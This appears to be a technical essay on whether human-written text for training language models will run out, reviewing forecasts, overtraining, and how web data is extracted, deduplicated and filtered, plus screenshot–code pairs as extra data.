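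Together, the books, articles, patents, court records, code and YouTube transcripts come to about 33 trillion tokens, roughly twice what Llama 3 trained on. A forecast of when text will run out therefore depends mostly on ordinary web pages.

### How fast demand grows

As in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One projection extends the past growth of the datasets used to train notable language models, which had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other starts with the expected growth of training compute and assumes that developers split it between model size and data in the compute-optimal way. Their forecast is a mixture of the two.

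The historical trend can be checked by hand. Suppose that the largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. To reach the effective stock they must grow 30-fold, and at 2.4 times a year this takes

t = ln(30) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years

which points to the end of 2027 or to 2028. The published median is 2028, and the 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

The compute-based projection gives a similar date. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 408 trillion tokens, according to the formula D = √(20C/6). This is a third more than the central estimate of 300 trillion but well inside its interval. Growth of 2.4 times a year would cover the difference in about four months.

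The two projections rest on different assumptions about how developers behave. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, datasets double each year. For datasets to grow 2.4 times a year, as in the historical trend, that ratio has to rise by about 44% a year. Extending the historical trend therefore assumes a steady move towards overtraining, which the compute-based projection does not.

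To see how far overtraining might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it for customers. The company picks the number of parameters N, the training tokens D and the price P of each token it sells, so as to maximize

profit = I(P − 2N) − 6ND

where I is the number of tokens it sells and the money is in units of computation. Customers buy more when the model is better and less when it is dearer. If price hardly affects how much they spend, the best policy is close to the Chinchilla ratio. If customers are more sensitive to price, a small, heavily trained model earns more, because the company can sell its output cheaply. One plausible-looking set of values gave 5-fold overtraining, and another gave about 100-fold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

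Models would be using all the available human-written text in 2027 with 5-fold overtraining, or in 2025 with 100-fold overtraining. The 100-fold date is only three years earlier than the date without overtraining because 100-fold overtraining takes just ten times the text at a given level of compute, and demand grows tenfold in 2.6 years anyway.

Villalobos and colleagues chose their values for customer demand as illustrations, not estimates from sales, so 2025 was not their forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. If the largest training runs did the same, they would reach full use of the stock of human-written text about 1.4 years earlier than with compute-optimal training. Llama 3 8B was overtrained nearly 100-fold, but because the model is small, this took only 15 trillion tokens. Only heavy overtraining of the largest models would bring the date of full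 use forward to 2025.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table varies one input at a time across a plausible range and keeps the others at their central values. The growth rates run from 2.0, which fourfold annual compute growth implies, to 2.7, a newer measurement from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*.

| Input | Range | Spread in the date of full use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size of the indexed web | 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens | 3.2 years |
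| Overtraining | 1-fold to 100-fold | 2.6 years |
| Share of text kept | 10% to 40% | 1.6 years |
| Growth of datasets | 2.7 to 2.0 times a year | 1.5 years |
| Gain from repetition | 2-fold to 5-fold | 1.0 year |

Uncertainty about the size of the web affects the projected date of full use most, because nobody knows the size to within a factor of ten. But the date is far more sensitive to a proportional change in the growth rate of datasets. Delaying full use by one year would take either 2.4 times as much text or a slowdown in dataset growth from 2.4 to 2.0 times a year.

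The same arithmetic applies to the proposals in the previous section. If all the code that developers discard from web pages were as valuable as text, and the supply grew by a factor of 10 to 20, developers would use it all up 2.6 to 3.4 years later. Those who call the web effectively unlimited are right that the supply could be many times larger than today's datasets, but at the growth rates of the early 2020s, the larger supply would last only a few more years.

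This sensitivity is also a reason not to read too much into a date. Datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year during a few years when companies were catching up with the Chinchilla result and had plenty of uncollected web text. As developers use more of the supply, good text becomes harder to find, and they have a reason to slow down, repeat more text or choose it better. A smooth curve that reaches the limit in 2028 shows how close the limit is, but actual datasets may well approach it gradually.

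### Why the date moved by four years

Between the two forecasts, the estimated stock of good text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons. First, the developers of RefinedWeb, a dataset made only of web pages, had shown that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated mixtures of books and papers. Web text therefore no longer had to be matched with an equal amount of scarcer text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Second, allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

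Together, these two changes multiply the supply by 10 to 25, slightly short of the full 30. The published figures are round, so the gap may mean little. With data use growing 2.4 times a year, a 30-fold increase in supply delays running out by 3.9 years, which accounts for the whole shift from 2024 to 2028.

Both changes happened because researchers found out more about what text a model could learn from, not because they discovered new text. The web pages already existed in 2022, but Villalobos and colleagues had counted them as low-quality. This supports one part of the optimists' case, since a pessimistic estimate turned out to be 30 times too low within two years. However, estimates can't rise in this way many more times, because the new one already covers the whole indexed web. Any further gains from filtering would have to come from the 60% to 90% of text that it excludes.

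### A real limit with probable ways around it

Villalobos and colleagues hold a view between the two sides. They think public human text is finite and training runs will soon need all of it, but they expect AI developers to find other ways to keep improving their models.

This is partly because progress would not stop as soon as developers were using all the available text. A developer could keep the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and go on adding parameters. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the size penalty, A/N^a, towards zero and leaves the data penalty, B/D^b, unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring as much improvement as raising compute up to 100-fold with unlimited data. However, it would require between 100 and 1,000 times the compute, and progress would slow and then level off after three to six years.

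Beyond that, they hope that models can learn from text generated by other models and from images, video and other kinds of data, and that researchers can find training methods that need less data. On training methods, they cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold every year, with a range of about 1.3-fold to 6-fold. Nobody had determined how much of this reduction came from using data better.

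They were less optimistic about choosing data more carefully, because the experiments they knew of had found modest benefits, in one case about equal to having 20% more text. Patel and Han later found that better datasets cut the compute needed 12-fold, which suggests that this view was too pessimistic, at least for small models.

Their main argument for expecting success is economic. Leading laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data. If data became the scarcer of the two, laboratories would shift spending towards it, and with enough money and effort some of the alternatives should work. This is a reasonable expectation about incentives, but it is not independent evidence that the methods can do what is needed. By their own account, text written by models had, in 2024, reliably improved other models only in fairly narrow subjects such as mathematics and programming.

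Epoch AI's follow-up tried to quantify the alternatives. It starts from 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, about 30 times the largest known dataset. Training on all of it would also take 30 times the parameters, and so 900 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach this "data wall" in about five years, roughly a year later than the 2028 forecast. This estimate does not discount for quality or allow for repetition.

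Epoch AI also counted images and video, adjusted for quality and repeated training passes, and estimated a stock of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens. The upper figure assumes a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, a stock that doubles by 2030, and ten training passes over all the data left after filtering. The calculation also treats a token of video as equal to a token of text, though Epoch AI acknowledges that there has been little research on whether training on one makes a model better at the other.

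By September 2025 the institute had become more pessimistic about text and more confident about other kinds of data. *AI in 2030* puts dataset growth at a factor of 2.7 a year and says developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. It also concludes that data as a whole won't run out by 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, and developers already seemed to be using a great deal of model-written text. Tens of millions of human-written tokens had been enough to start a process that generated trillions for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

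Epoch AI adds that the conclusion holds as long as at least one of these two sources proves workable and worth the cost. Having two independent options makes a shortage less likely than relying on one would. But neither source is human-written text, so the forecast that such text will run out could still come true if training data keeps growing to 2030 as Epoch AI expects.

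## How much web text is usable after extraction, deduplication and filtering

The forecast that developers will be using all human-written text around 2028 assumes they keep 10% to 40% of the text on the web. The pipelines that turn Common Crawl into training data usually keep less. But much of what they remove is in another language or duplicates text they keep. How much of the rest is useless depends on the developer's compute.

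The main steps have changed little since 2023. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a pipeline that extracts the text from each page's HTML, keeps pages in English and Chinese, removes near-duplicates, and scores the remaining pages with two language models. Pipelines differ mainly in how strict each step is and in the order of the later steps.

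### Extracting the text

Most web pages surround their main text with menus, advertisements and links to other articles. Common Crawl's plain-text files keep much of this clutter, so the developers of newer datasets start from the HTML instead and use a program called an extractor to find the main text. Most extractors rely on hand-written rules, such as rules about the density of text in each part of the page.

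The choice of text extractor affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM, a test bed for comparing ways of preparing training data. They trained otherwise identical models on text extracted in three ways and scored them on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The model trained on Common Crawl's own plain text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from the extractors Trafilatura and Resiliparse scored 24.5 and 24.1. Li and colleagues chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as Trafilatura.

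The choice of extractor affects how much good text a developer gets from the same pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an Nvidia dataset, compared the extractors jusText and Trafilatura on 13 crawls. After the same filtering, jusText gave 1,380 billion tokens and Trafilatura 994 billion. A classifier that rates educational value put 104 billion of the jusText tokens in its top grades, about 29% more than it found in the Trafilatura text. Models trained on the two versions did about equally well.

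Rule-based extractors do worst on material that isn't ordinary prose. They often drop formulas, flatten tables and lose the indentation of code. *AICC* replaces the rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. A program first removes scripts and style code and cuts the page into blocks, such as paragraphs, lists and tables. It then shortens the long blocks, since the first 200 characters of a paragraph are usually enough to recognize what it is. The model can only label each block "main" or "other", so it cannot invent text. The program then copies the main blocks from the original page.

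Running even a small model on every page would cost too much. But most sites build their pages from templates, and the developers group Common Crawl's 300 billion pages into about 1.2 billion clusters with similar layouts. They run the model on one page from each cluster, or 0.4% of the total, and convert its labels into rules for the rest of the cluster.

The table compares this parser with Trafilatura on 7,887 pages that the AICC team annotated. A score of 100 means the extracted text matches the annotation perfectly.

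| Content | Trafilatura | AICC's parser |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 64 | 82 |
| Formulas | 61 | 94 |
| Code blocks | 13 | 91 |

The trained models improved much less. With identical filtering, a model trained on 62 billion tokens of the newly parsed text averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on Trafilatura's text. Formulas and code presumably make up too little of the web to affect a general average much. Better parsing recovers technical material that earlier datasets lost, which matters for mathematics and programming, but it cannot add pages the crawler never collected.

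### Languages and simple rules

Language identification usually removes the most text from an English-only dataset. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) first dropped pages from 4.6 million blocklisted domains, mainly fraudulent and adult sites. They then removed non-English pages with a small classifier that recognizes 176 languages from short sequences of letters. These two steps left 48% of the documents, and the language filter accounted for most of the loss. A developer building a multilingual model could have used much of the text it removed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that about 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English.

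The RefinedWeb pipeline then uses simple rules to remove spam and leftover clutter. It deletes pages with too many repeated lines, too many symbols or an unusual length, and it cuts individual lines such as "3 likes". These rules halved what remained, leaving 23% of the original. A model with one billion parameters averaged 54.3% on six tasks after training on the filtered text, and 52.7% after training on the unfiltered English text.

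A rule can help the model and still remove too much. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested the rules behind C4, an older dataset from Google. The most helpful was to delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, but this removed about 30% of all tokens. To find cheaper rules, they measured more than 50 statistics on a good dataset and a poor one, and looked for values that were more common in the poor one. They chose three rules, which delete a page if:

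- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. FineWeb also kept C4's rule that removes any page containing a curly bracket. The rule catches stray JavaScript, but it must also delete many pages that explain programming.

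### Finding near-duplicates

Websites copy each other's articles and reuse licences and templates, and crawlers revisit pages that haven't changed. Early evidence that the resulting duplication harms models came from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on the standard datasets of the time copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization, and suggested that methods fast enough for such large datasets will always miss some duplicates.

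Exact copies are easy to find, but pages that differ by a few words are harder. Checking every pair in a set of ten billion pages would take about 5 × 10^19 comparisons. MinHash, a technique from 1997, avoids this by reducing each page to a short list of numbers that tend to match when two pages are similar.

Suppose that two pages contain these sentences:

- Page A: the museum opens at nine every day
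- Page B: the museum opens at ten every day

The program splits each sentence into overlapping pairs of words. Each page has six pairs. Four pairs are on both pages, and there are eight different pairs in all. The similarity s of the pages is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of different pairs:

s = 4/8 = 0.5

A hash function assigns each pair a number that looks random but is always the same for that pair. For each function, MinHash records only the smallest number assigned to any pair on the page. The table shows four functions, with the numbers limited to 1 to 8 for simplicity.

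| Word pair | Found on | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the museum | A and B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| museum opens | A and B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| opens at | A and B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| every day | A and B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| at nine | A | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| nine every | A | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| at ten | B | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| ten every | B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Smallest on A** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
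| **Smallest on B** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under any one function, each of the eight pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number. The recorded numbers agree when that pair is on both pages and differ when it is on only one, so the chance of agreement is s. Here the numbers agree for two of the four functions, which happens to give the exact value of s. Real pipelines use many more functions, because an estimate from four is very rough.

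FineWeb uses sequences of five words and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages have about a 5% chance of matching if their similarity is 0.5, 77% if it is 0.75 and over 99.9% if it is 0.9. The computer can look up pages that share an identical group of hashes without comparing every pair. It then clusters matching pages and keeps one at random from each cluster. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even when A and C are less alike.

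MinHash compares whole pages, so it misses passages repeated across otherwise different pages. Developers find these with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the text that follows it, so that identical passages end up next to each other. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that this method found one drop-down menu of month names 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

The RefinedWeb pipeline used both methods and deleted any repeated passage of more than 50 tokens. This halved the text again, to just over 10% of the original, and raised the small model's average score from 54.3% to 56.2%. Penedo and colleagues also tried the steps on four existing datasets. Deduplication improved all four, but the simple quality rules made one slightly worse.

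### When deduplication goes too far

After language identification and basic filtering rules, the FineWeb developers had 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Removing duplicates across all the crawls left 4 trillion. A model trained on a sample of those 4 trillion tokens did little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. The developers had expected stricter deduplication to help even more.

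To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from late 2013. Their procedure had started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting any page that resembled one it had already kept. It had kept 31 billion tokens of the 2013 crawl and deleted about 460 billion. They removed duplicates within the deleted text and trained a model on the remaining 171 billion tokens. This model did better than one trained on the 31 billion kept tokens. The kept pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

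When deduplication ran across crawls, a page from 2013 survived only if nothing like it appeared in any later crawl. Good pages probably stay online longer, so the crawler collects them repeatedly and deduplication reduces each to a single copy. Junk that appeared only once is not reduced, so its share of the dataset rises. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few dozen copies can do harm.

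The FineWeb team deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this data performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. Further filtering reduced the total to the 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb dataset. That figure overstates the supply of unique text, because a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times. A forecast that starts from this figure and then allows for several epochs of training would count some of the repetition twice.

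Other open datasets have the same problem. Su and colleagues estimate that about 1 trillion of the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM's main dataset are distinct, as are about 0.2 trillion of the 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a recent open training run, reports combining these two datasets without removing the overlap between them.

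### Quality classifiers

The last step, and often the strictest, is a classifier that scores each page and discards those below a threshold. The DCLM classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, which makes it simple enough to run on trillions of tokens. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages, so that it learned to tell the two apart. The examples of good text that worked best were instructions with model answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Training the classifier to look for text like Wikipedia instead lowered the score on the 22 tasks from 41.0 to 35.7.

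Stricter thresholds worked better. Models trained on the top 10% of pages scored 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The whole pipeline kept 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to this data and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

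The filtered web text also worked well without curated sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code improved three less strictly filtered datasets but lowered DCLM's score from 31.1 to 29.9. This is further evidence against the 2022 forecast's assumption that good web text is useful only in proportion to the supply of books and papers.

To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a large language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept pages with a predicted score of at least 3, about 9% of FineWeb. Training on this selection raised a model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. But the selection favours subjects such as history and education over business, entertainment and travel, and models trained on the full FineWeb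 were better at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web text.

Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate highly. Su and colleagues ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on one crawl and found that, of the pages at least one classifier rated highly, only 10% were rated highly by both. A strict threshold on a single classifier therefore discards many pages that another would rank among the best.

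Su and colleagues combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores. This raised the share of tokens rated high quality from 11% with the DCLM classifier alone to 25%, and the trained model did slightly better on average. They also found that the usual simple rules deleted 18% of the text that the educational classifier rated highly. Exempting that text from the rules raised the MMLU score from 54.1% to 57.5%.

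The Nemotron-CC dataset contains 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of human-written English, about four times as many as DCLM. A model trained on one trillion tokens of a mixture based on Nemotron-CC scored 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for the DCLM version. The comparison slightly overstates how well Nemotron-CC's looser filtering works, because the dataset also includes 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model rewrote or generated from the originals. Even so, the result suggests that DCLM's filter discarded a lot of usable text.

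### What the published totals count

Even the amount of text in Common Crawl depends on who is counting. Villalobos and colleagues give a central estimate of 130 trillion tokens, while the DCLM pool contains 240 trillion, although it includes only crawls from before 2023. The estimate of 130 trillion comes from 75 billion distinct addresses with about 7,000 bytes of text each, at four bytes per token:

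75 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 131 trillion

The DCLM pool has 200 billion documents averaging 1,200 tokens each, compared with 1,750 in the other estimate. Its larger total must therefore come from having more documents, most likely because DCLM counts a page again each time the crawler captured it. By 2024, Common Crawl had captured more than 250 billion pages, over three times the number of distinct addresses.

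The table lists some of the main open datasets. Most of them draw on the same crawls, so their sizes cannot be added together.

| Dataset | Source | Tokens kept | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Common Crawl, English | 5 trillion | Just over 10% of the original crawl data |
| FineWeb (2024) | 96 crawls, English | 15 trillion | Pages repeated across crawls |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Pool of 240 trillion tokens, English | 3.8 trillion | About 1 trillion distinct tokens |
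| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 99 crawls, English | 4.4 trillion | Distinct human-written tokens only |
| MINT-1T (2024) | Web pages and PDFs | About 1 trillion | Documents with their images in place |
| AICC (2025) | Two crawls, many languages | 7.3 trillion | Text from the model-based parser |
| Common Corpus (2026) | Public sources, many languages | 2 trillion | Out-of-copyright or openly licensed text |

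Language makes a large difference to these totals. AICC took 7.3 trillion tokens from two crawls, more than Nemotron-CC kept from 99, partly because AICC includes many languages and partly because Nemotron-CC removes repeats across crawls. The developers of Common Corpus, which follows a strict copyright rule, found a negligible number of duplicates in it, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). Patent claims were the largest part of the sample used in that paper, so a corpus with few duplicates can still be far from a balanced selection of human writing.

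### The argument against filtering

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run must repeat it more often, and the model learns less with each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this effect in models trained on images and captions. A filter that kept about 10% of the data gave better results in short runs, but the unfiltered data did better beyond 450 million iterations, when the model had trained on each filtered example about 32 times.

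The best filtering threshold for text also seems to loosen as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that at 10^23 FLOP a developer should keep the top 10% of a RefinedWeb-style pool, or the top 30% of Nemotron-CC. These shares grow with compute to the power 0.14 for the RefinedWeb-style pool and 0.25 for Nemotron-CC. If those trends continued, the best share would be about 26% of the RefinedWeb-style pool at 10^26 FLOP, and nearly all of Nemotron-CC at 10^25.

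In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the extreme case of using no filter. They wanted to find the lowest loss a dataset can give with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they varied model size and training length, up to more than 100 epochs, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool. They applied standard filters to each sample, so that the filtered and unfiltered versions had roughly the same relative sizes as they would at full scale. On the smallest sample they compared five filters:

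| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% |

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, learned more from text passed through the milder filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing when trained on the unfiltered text than when trained on any filtered version. For these larger models, training on unfiltered text therefore gave better predictions of clean English, which the filters are supposed to select for.

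The full DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of such a small sample, which may have put the filtered data at a disadvantage. But models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues compared them with models given 100 million DCLM tokens.

They also added junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little harm to the larger models. Web pages with their words in random order helped a model with 330 million parameters, which did better when trained on the real pages plus twice as many scrambled ones than on the real pages alone. Scrambling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that they are connected. A small model has no capacity to spare for this, so adding scrambled pages makes it learn less from the good ones.

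Unfiltered text needs a lot of compute to overtake filtered text. For a model with one billion parameters, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch when the pool had 670 million tokens, three epochs when it had 2 billion, and ten when it had 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the whole DCLM pool, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs, and both assumptions gave a crossing point near 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest recent training runs, and ten times a published forecast for 2030.

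A run of that size is hard to imagine with present methods. From C = 6ND, training at 600 tokens per parameter would mean a model of about 17 trillion parameters making some 42 passes over the 240 trillion tokens. With four passes, the model would need about 174 trillion parameters for the same compute. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the full one, so the crossing point is very uncertain.

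Mohri and colleagues say that filtering remains important when compute is limited. They tested only dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, and did not reweight the data or train the models further. Their pool contains few AI-written pages because it ends before 2023. They expect false statements to do more damage than junk, since a model trained repeatedly on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a small check of four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

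They also note that a small sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl. They don't expect this to change their conclusions, but it may matter more than they think. The smallest sample is about one part in 360,000 of the pool, so a page with 300,000 copies in the pool would appear in the sample about once. Random sampling had in effect already broken up the huge clusters of copies that the FineWeb developers blame for most of the harm. The experiments are good evidence that large models can do without quality filters, but they barely test whether the models can do without deduplication.

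### How much of the web is usable

Villalobos and colleagues based their range of 10% to 40% on RefinedWeb and on an experiment in which keeping about 10% of a Common Crawl sample gave the best results. DCLM's figure is far lower, at 1.6%, partly because its pool includes repeated captures and every language, while the final dataset is almost all English.

Nemotron-CC allows a fairer comparison. If 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are in English, there are about 58 trillion English tokens. Nemotron-CC's 4.4 trillion distinct tokens are 7.5% of that, a little below the range given by Villalobos and colleagues. One reason is that they meant their percentages for text that developers had already deduplicated, but applied them to an estimate that removes only repeated addresses, so the same article at ten addresses is counted ten times.

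However, the filtering experiments suggest that the usable share of web text rises with compute, because a very large model can learn from pages that would only hinder a small one. In the forecast, all the available text would be in use at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute at which Mohri and colleagues expect unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. At that scale, the best filter would probably be looser than today's but would still remove some text.

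Changing the estimate of the usable share moves the forecast date by only one to two years. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, lowering the share from 20% to 7.5% means they would use up all the usable text about 13 months sooner. Raising it to 100%, which counts junk pages as equal to good text, delays that date by about 22 months.

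## Source code as data: web pages paired with their code, and public repositories

Developers discard each page's code before they filter web text. Those who call the web's supply effectively unlimited want to train on that code too, paired with an image of the page as a browser displays it. Language models have already trained for years on software from public repositories. Estimates so far put the effective stock of web text at about 300 trillion tokens, so either kind of code would have to add many trillions to change the forecasts much.

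### How a page–source pair works

To pair a web page with its code, a program downloads the page's HTML and the style sheets and images it refers to, opens the page in an automated browser and saves a screenshot. In training, the model receives the screenshot and predicts the code one token at a time, much as it would predict the next word of an article. The page's own code is the correct answer.

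In 2017, Beltramelli trained a model on a much simpler version of this task. Given a screenshot shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels and the last 48 tokens of code, the model predicted the next token in a small language he had designed for the task. The language described buttons and columns but not the text on them. The model got about 12% of tokens wrong on web interfaces and about 22% on phone interfaces.

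Those interfaces came from a random generator that could make at most 310,000 different ones, so specifying one takes log₂(310,000), or about 18 bits. The code for an interface averages about 1,300 tokens, and a model with Chinchilla's loss would need around 3,700 bits to encode ordinary text of that length. Apart from the random letters on their labels, the synthetic pages therefore contained very little new information for their length.

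Lee and colleagues trained Pix2Struct on 80 million real web pages for a different purpose, to understand any image containing text. They used web pages because the HTML shows how words and pictures belong together. After further training on each of nine tasks, the model set new records on six. On questions about charts it scored 58.6, compared with 45.5 for the previous best system and 41.8 for Donut, an earlier model trained only to transcribe the text in images. Training on web pages therefore taught Pix2Struct something about charts and diagrams that Donut had not learned from transcription alone, although the two models also differed in other ways. On scanned documents, Pix2Struct scored 76.6, behind the 84.7 achieved with separate text-recognition software.

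### Synthetic pages instead of real ones

The next step was to train a model to write complete, working page code from a screenshot. Laurençon, Tronchon and Sanh (2024), in *Unlocking the conversion of Web Screenshots into HTML Code*, considered using Common Crawl for this but decided against it. Real HTML is full of comments, scripts and embedded data that have no visible effect. Many pages are too long for a model to process, and many depend on style sheets and scripts stored in other files, so the HTML alone doesn't reproduce the design.

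The web pages in the WebSight dataset are synthetic. A small language model wrote several million ideas for websites, such as a restaurant chain with a large photograph of a dish at the top. A larger model that specialized in code turned the ideas into pages, using a styling system that keeps all the style information inside the HTML. After filtering, the dataset had 2 million pages with screenshots.

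The model trained on WebSight could reproduce simple designs and even turned a handwritten sketch into a working page. It struggled with complex layouts and with pages containing a lot of text. Its loss on held-out WebSight pages kept falling for several epochs, but the model got no better at websites unlike those in the dataset, so it was mostly learning how WebSight pages look. The team therefore chose which version to keep by looking at its output.

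### From half a billion pages to 2.56 million pairs

*WebCode2M* uses real pages, sampling about 0.5 billion of the 3.35 billion in a Common Crawl archive from late 2023. Its filters first removed pages with more than 10,240 characters of HTML or 20,480 of style code, along with very short ones. The pipeline then deleted comments, scripts, hidden elements and unused style rules from the remaining pages and merged separate style sheets into each page. Rendering the cleaned pages took about 80% of a month's processing time.

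Many of the screenshots were poor, often because images had failed to load. Six annotators scored 10,000 of them, giving a point each for qualities such as a designed layout and the absence of large blank areas. The team trained a classifier on these scores and discarded the 52.5% of pages that it scored below two out of five. After the team had removed offensive content and identical screenshots, 2.56 million pairs remained, with an average of 5,366 tokens of code each:

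2.56 million / 500 million ≈ 0.5% of pages

2.56 million × 5,366 ≈ 14 billion tokens

The introduction to *WebCode2M* gives an average of 31,216 tokens per page, which would make the total 80 billion. But the paper's comparison of datasets lists that average for Design2Code, a test set of 484 real pages, and the longest training page in WebCode2M has only 16,668 tokens.

Fourteen billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. At the same yield, processing all 75 billion distinct addresses in Common Crawl would have given the developers about 2 trillion tokens. That estimate is optimistic because the style sheets and images of many older pages are no longer online.

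However, the low yield reflects the team's budget as much as the quality of the web. Pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive average 185 kilobytes, 18 times the limit on HTML, and the team set the limit partly because long pages slowed down training. A richer developer could drop it. The annotators gave 20% of the screenshots at least two points, and real pages as long as those in Design2Code would supply far more code:

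75 billion × 20% × 31,216 ≈ 470 trillion tokens

That is more than the effective stock of web text, which would support the optimists if only the number of tokens mattered. But websites reuse their templates, so AICC could sort Common Crawl's pages into only about 1.2 billion groups with similar layouts. One page from each group would contain about 6 trillion tokens in total at WebCode2M's average length, or 37 trillion at Design2Code's. Both figures include the visible text, which the forecasts have already counted.

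Rendering so many pages would also be slow. *PIXELRAG* (2026) estimates that opening 7 million articles in a browser one at a time would take about 30 days, mostly spent waiting for files to download. It avoided the wait by first copying all the files to local machines.

The cost helped keep synthetic pages popular, according to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026). Newer collections of pairs are often much smaller than WebCode2M. *WebRenderBench* (2025) contains 45,100 company home pages, saved with all their files, and *ScreenCoder* (2025) used 50,000 pairs. *VisRefiner* (2026) still excludes pages that need external files and uses a language model to rewrite the rest in a uniform style.

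### How much a rendered page adds

Although a screenshot adds no information to the source that determines it, the source does add some to the screenshot, because programmers can write the same page in many ways. If X is the source and Y the screenshot, the information that remains in the source for someone who has already seen the screenshot is

H(X | Y) = H(X) − H(Y)

A model given the screenshot can get the words, colours and positions from it, so it has less to learn from the code than a model given only the code. The code still adds details the screenshot doesn't show, such as the names a programmer gave to parts of the page, but much of this is arbitrary. By this measure, a screenshot paired with its code mainly teaches how code relates to appearance and, apart from any photographs, adds few facts about the world.

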